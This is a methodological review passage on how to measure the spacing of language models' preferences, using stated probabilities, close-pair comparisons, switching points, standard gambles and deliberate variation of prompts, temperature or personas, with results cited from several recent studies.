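When token probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can ask the model how likely it is to choose each option. This works with any provider, but the stated numbers may not match the model's choices. Sun and Zhang repeated their study with a prompt that asked for percentages. GPT-4o put its chance of buying Pampers between 42 and 49 percent at every price. When asked to choose, it almost always picked Pampers if they were cheaper than Huggies, and only about half the time at 34 cents.

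Stated probabilities are sometimes better estimates of whether an answer is correct. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite research on older OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose stated confidence was often better calibrated than the proportions from repeated answers. In their own study, Luna was better calibrated than JEV on the one task where it wrote out its probabilities. But Case V needs a prediction of the model's own choice, which is different from an estimate of whether that choice is correct.

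Huang and colleagues used stated probabilities in their study of 300 airports because reading token probabilities or sampling choices was impractical at that scale. Each model's favourite destinations settled after a few repetitions, so the method is at least repeatable. GPT-4o's answers of 42 to 49 percent were also repeatable, but they would have placed the two brands nearly the same distance apart at every price.

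## Can the questions be changed so that the answers reveal distances?

In many cases, they can. If a model always prefers a car to a kayak, repeating the question won't show how far apart the two are, but we can ask how much money the model would accept instead of the car, or what chance of something better it would give up the car for. The point at which the choice changes measures a distance, and it is easier to find when the model answers each question consistently.

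### Comparing closer items

The smallest change is to ask the usual question about items that lie closer together on the scale. Mazeika and colleagues automate this with a program that starts with random pairs, using each outcome equally often, and fits a scale to the answers. For every untried pair, it computes the difference between the two fitted means and counts how often the two outcomes have already appeared. It draws the next batch from pairs that are low on both measures. If there are too few such pairs, it relaxes the limits, then fills any remaining places at random. It then collects the new answers, refits the scale and repeats.

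Close pairs are worth choosing because comparing distant items reveals very little about how far apart they are. The table shows the number of independent comparisons needed under Case V to measure one pair's distance with a standard error of 0.1.

| True distance | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 160 |
| 1 | 230 |
| 2 | 760 |
| 3 | 6,900 |
| 5 | 13 million |

Distances are still measured in units of the judge's noise, so this only works if the answers to the close pairs are divided. If even the closest pairs get unanimous answers, comparing them only confirms the order. For the consistent judge with items at 0, 2.5, 5 and 10, we would have to insert eight new items to bring all neighbours within 1 unit of each other. That is easy if the items are sums of money, but hard if they are events that must be evenly spread between a kayak and an asteroid strike.

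Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step that fills in answers for untried pairs when the fitted scale confidently predicts the winner. These filled-in answers repeat the scale's own predictions, so they add no information about distances. If the program enters them as certain wins, they push the items further apart.

Recent methods for selecting comparisons mostly aim to recover the order. Jayasinghe and colleagues compared a rule that picks the pair with the least predictable outcome with three rules that estimate how one more answer would change the ranking or the separation between scores. They judged each rule mainly by how well it recovered simulated rankings. The unpredictability rule did best with low to moderate noise, and the separation rule did best with the most noise. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a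 method that chooses the prompt as well as the pair of models to compare. This can save effort when only the ranking matters, but it makes distances harder to estimate because each pair's proportion depends on which prompts the method chose.

### Changing an amount until the choice flips

If one option contains a quantity, we can vary it until the model changes its choice. Mazeika and colleagues offered a choice between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and found the indifference point, the later sum at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. Dividing $1,000 by the indifference point gives the present value of a dollar received after that delay.

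Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year, so a dollar in a year is worth 67 cents today. If it discounts exponentially, with value falling by the same share each year, its indifference point at five years will be about $7,600. If it discounts hyperbolically, with value falling as 1/(1 + k × delay), the point will be $3,500. We can tell the two kinds of discounting apart even if every answer is unanimous.

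If a model chooses consistently, we don't need to ask every question in the grid. With bisection, we ask about a sum in the middle of the range, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. If the middle is the geometric mean of the two ends, seven questions narrow a range of $500–$30,000 to two sums about 3 percent apart.

A sharp switch makes the result more precise. If a model always takes $1,000 now over $1,480 later, but always prefers $1,520 later, its indifference point lies between those two sums. The slope of the logistic curve is infinite in this case, for the same reason that a Case V distance can be, but we only need the curve's midpoint. Noise is more of a problem for bisection, because one stray answer can make the procedure discard the half that contains the indifference point. For a noisy model, it is safer to ask about the whole grid and fit a curve.

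Many current models switch sharply. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a sure number of game tokens or a coin toss worth ten tokens on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a switching point of 9.5, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98. We would expect this from a model that always gambles when the sure payment is 9 tokens and never gambles when it is 10. Smaller steps between the sure payments would narrow the interval. Most of the frontier models switched this abruptly, although Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several situations.

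We should find the switching point with the options in both orders. A model that favours whichever option comes first will switch at a different sum in each order, as GPT-4o's choices between money and a car suggest, and the indifference point probably lies between the two sums.

Some models have no switching point. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on choices between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model still picked the larger sum about half the time, and raising that sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. Its choice depended mainly on the position of the options. Buchanan and Foster, however, found a switching point in all twelve of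 their models when they changed one portfolio in steps from worse than a reference portfolio to better.

A switching point should also move when the payoffs change. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested this in a bargaining game by changing what a player receives for rejecting an offer. Only one of twelve models had a threshold that matched that payoff. Another model acquired a threshold only after the payoffs changed, and that threshold matched the typical human value instead. The study calls this a memorised boundary. A scale built from such thresholds would describe human behaviour the model had learned about, not its own preferences over the payoffs.

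This design measures distances in dollars. If a model would trade a kayak for $600 and a car for $9,000, the two are $8,400 apart. But equal steps in dollars may not be equal steps in preference, since an extra $1,000 may matter less on top of $100,000 than on top of nothing. Some outcomes, such as an asteroid strike, also have no sensible price.

### Offering gambles

Gambles can put any set of outcomes on one scale, with or without a price. In the standard gamble, which *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) used with people, the chooser picks either a sure prize, such as €30, or a lottery that pays €5,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing. We vary p until the two options are equally attractive. If we set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, then

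U(sure prize) = p × U(best) + (1 − p) × U(worst) = p

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists if choices between lotteries meet certain conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists four. The chooser can compare any two lotteries, never chooses in cycles, and ignores whatever two lotteries have in common. The fourth condition, continuity, requires that if one outcome falls between two others in value, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* explains that the resulting utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The ratio of one gap between utilities to another is therefore meaningful, unlike when utility represents only an order.

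Suppose utility follows the original positions of our four items, with A at 0, B at 0.5, C at 1 and D at 2. A gamble that gives D with probability p and A otherwise is worth 2p. B is worth 0.5, so as p rises the judge switches from B to the gamble at p = 0.25. C is worth 1, so the judge switches from C to the gamble at p = 0.5. The consistent judge, with items at 0, 2.5, 5 and 10, switches at the same probabilities because the distances between its items are in the same ratios.

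We can find B's switching point by bisection. The first question offers B or a 0.5 chance of D, and the judge gambles. The second offers B or a 0.25 chance of D, which are worth exactly the same. Suppose the judge takes the sure item in a tie, as most models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) usually did when a gamble and a sure payment had the same average value. The next five questions offer chances of 0.375, 0.3125 and so on down to 0.258, and the judge gambles each time. B's switching point is therefore between 0.25 and 0.258, an interval 1/128 wide. Seven questions about C put its switching point between 0.5 and 0.508.

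Fourteen consistent answers placed the items at about 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the gaps between neighbouring items have the correct 1:1:2 ratio. When the same judge compared the items directly, 120 unanimous answers gave only their order.

The unit here is the distance from the worst item to the best, so the choice of those two items matters. If the worst is an asteroid strike, a kayak and a horse may both have switching points so close to 1 that we can't tell them apart. A better method is to use nearby items as the best and worst outcomes and link the results in a chain. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) notes that such a chain gives one estimate per item and no measure of error. We can check the estimates with extra gambles. In our example, a sure C should be as good as a gamble between B and D when the chance of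 D is one third, because C is a third of the way from B to D.

A model that follows an absolute rule may never switch. If it refuses to accept even a one-in-a-million risk to a life for any sum of money, its choices appear to violate continuity, and no finite distance on this scale describes them.

### How closely do models follow expected utility?

Mazeika and colleagues placed gambles such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" on the same fitted scale as ordinary outcomes. In larger models, each gamble's position was closer to the weighted average of its outcomes' positions. This supports the theory, but the test isn't very demanding, because a gamble usually ranks between its best and worst outcomes, which limits the error even if the spacing is wrong.

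In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models mostly preferred the option with the higher average payoff. But prospect theory, which allows a chooser to weigh gains, losses and probabilities unevenly, fitted eight of the nine models best. Those eight models therefore departed systematically from maximizing average payoff, and some of these departures could distort a scale.

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) gave 54 models lotteries, surveys and personal dilemmas, and found that more capable models tended to answer more coherently. But many models treated lotteries with a $10 prize as arithmetic problems and chose the higher average payoff. Fish and colleagues had to raise the stakes to $1,000 or more to see clear differences between models.

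Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are so stable because they calculate expected value. If a model converts a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens into an expected 10 and compares that with a sure 9, its switching point shows only that it can multiply. A gamble between a kayak and a car contains no numbers except the probabilities, so it is a better test unless the model substitutes the items' market prices.

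### Risk attitudes and misread probabilities

Dislike of risk can also distort the scale. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10 percent of a gamble's average value to get a sure payment instead when that average was $10, and 24 percent when it was $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that someone may choose a small sure sum because they dislike risk or because they have little use for more money. Expected-utility theory combines these two reasons in one curve. That curve is suitable for predicting choices between gambles, but not for measuring how much more a model values a car than a kayak when neither is at risk.

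Misread probabilities are a separate problem, because they violate the theory. Suppose the judge in our example treats every probability p as if it were p². B's switching point is then 0.5 and C's is 0.71, so we would put the items at 0, 0.5, 0.71 and 1 instead of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. All the answers could be consistent, so bisection would not reveal the error, but the extra gamble would. On the distorted scale, C should be as good as a gamble that gives D with probability 0.41 and B otherwise, but the judge would switch at 0.58.

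If the outcomes are amounts, we can avoid this distortion by using only coin tosses. Suppose a model is indifferent between these two gambles:

$1,000 or $200, and x or $100

Then we replace the $1,000 with x and find the amount y that makes the model indifferent again:

x or $200, and y or $100

In both cases, the larger prize has to rise enough to make up for the same drop from $200 to $100. The step from $1,000 to x is therefore worth as much as the step from x to y, even if the model gives the two sides of the coin unequal weights. (Those weights must be the same in all four gambles.)

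The wording of a gamble can also matter as much as its odds. When Mikaelson and colleagues offered Claude Opus 5 either a guaranteed 14 in every 100 decisions without human review or a gamble that averaged 45, it chose the guaranteed 14. In its explanation, it rejected the idea that it should maximise its own autonomy, and it took the risk of a safety review as evidence that the framework behind the gamble was unreliable. The switching point in such a scenario therefore depends on how the model interprets the gamble as well as on how much it values independent decisions.

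Even a well-behaved lottery scale may not predict other behaviour. Fish and colleagues found that a model's answers to risk surveys, but not its lottery choices, predicted how risky its advice on personal dilemmas was. They measured overall appetite for risk, not distances between outcomes, so this is only indirect evidence against lottery scales.

### Adding variation on purpose

We can also get mixed answers on unanimous pairs by varying the prompt, the role the model plays or the temperature. This often produces moderate proportions that Case V can scale, but the scale's unit is then the spread produced by whatever we varied.

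Suppose rewording a question shifts the gap between two items by a normally distributed random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The higher item then wins in a fraction Φ(gap / s) of the wordings. This is the Case V formula with s in place of the judge's noise, so a more varied set of wordings shortens every estimated distance. If rewording affects some pairs more than others, the relative spacing also changes, as it does with unequal noise.

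Raising the temperature gives distances in the same unit as token probabilities do. Items at 0, 5, 10 and 20 in log-odds move to 0, 1, 2 and 4 at a temperature of 5, and the majorities for neighbouring pairs are 73, 73 and 88 percent. Counting the answers could then recover the spacing, provided the model can answer only "A" or "B". But commercial services rarely allow such high temperatures. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores for its top two answers sometimes differed by more than 14. With a gap of 14, a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2.

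Rewording has little effect on some models. Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote their token gamble in 37 ways without changing its content. With the most variable fifth of the results left out, the switching point didn't move at all for GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6, but it moved by 0.86 tokens for Claude Opus 5. Larger changes can have more effect. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English changed the choice proportions of eight models by about 0.20 on average. A scale based on answers pooled across languages would therefore have a different unit from one based on English rewordings.

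The spread across wordings is the right unit if we want to know how reliably a model prefers one item to another across the ways people ask. In that case, the wordings should be a sample of real requests. The precision depends mostly on how many wordings we use, not on how often we repeat each one. The spread should also be about the same for every pair. We can test this by checking whether the distances add up across sets of three items.

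When a model answers as different personas, the scale's unit is the amount of disagreement between the simulated people. Mazeika and colleagues imitated a citizens' assembly this way by giving a model profiles based on US census data, having each simulated citizen vote on pairs of outcomes, and recording the share of votes for each outcome. As with Thurstone's students, the result describes a population, so it is useful only if the study is about that population and the personas disagree as real people do.

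Personas can widen the range of answers. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured the spread of answers in bits, with a higher number meaning that answers were more evenly divided. Giving models information about each simulated person from one questionnaire raised the spread on another from 1.24 to 2.01 bits, close to the 2.20 bits among real respondents. Raising the temperature never had a comparable effect.

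But a realistic amount of disagreement isn't enough if the personas disagree about the wrong things. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 different people and compared the answers with real survey results. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the average error was 0.46. Varying the wording and the order of the options reduced this error by 21 percent. When they instead asked the model to estimate the distribution of the public's answers, the error was 0.22.
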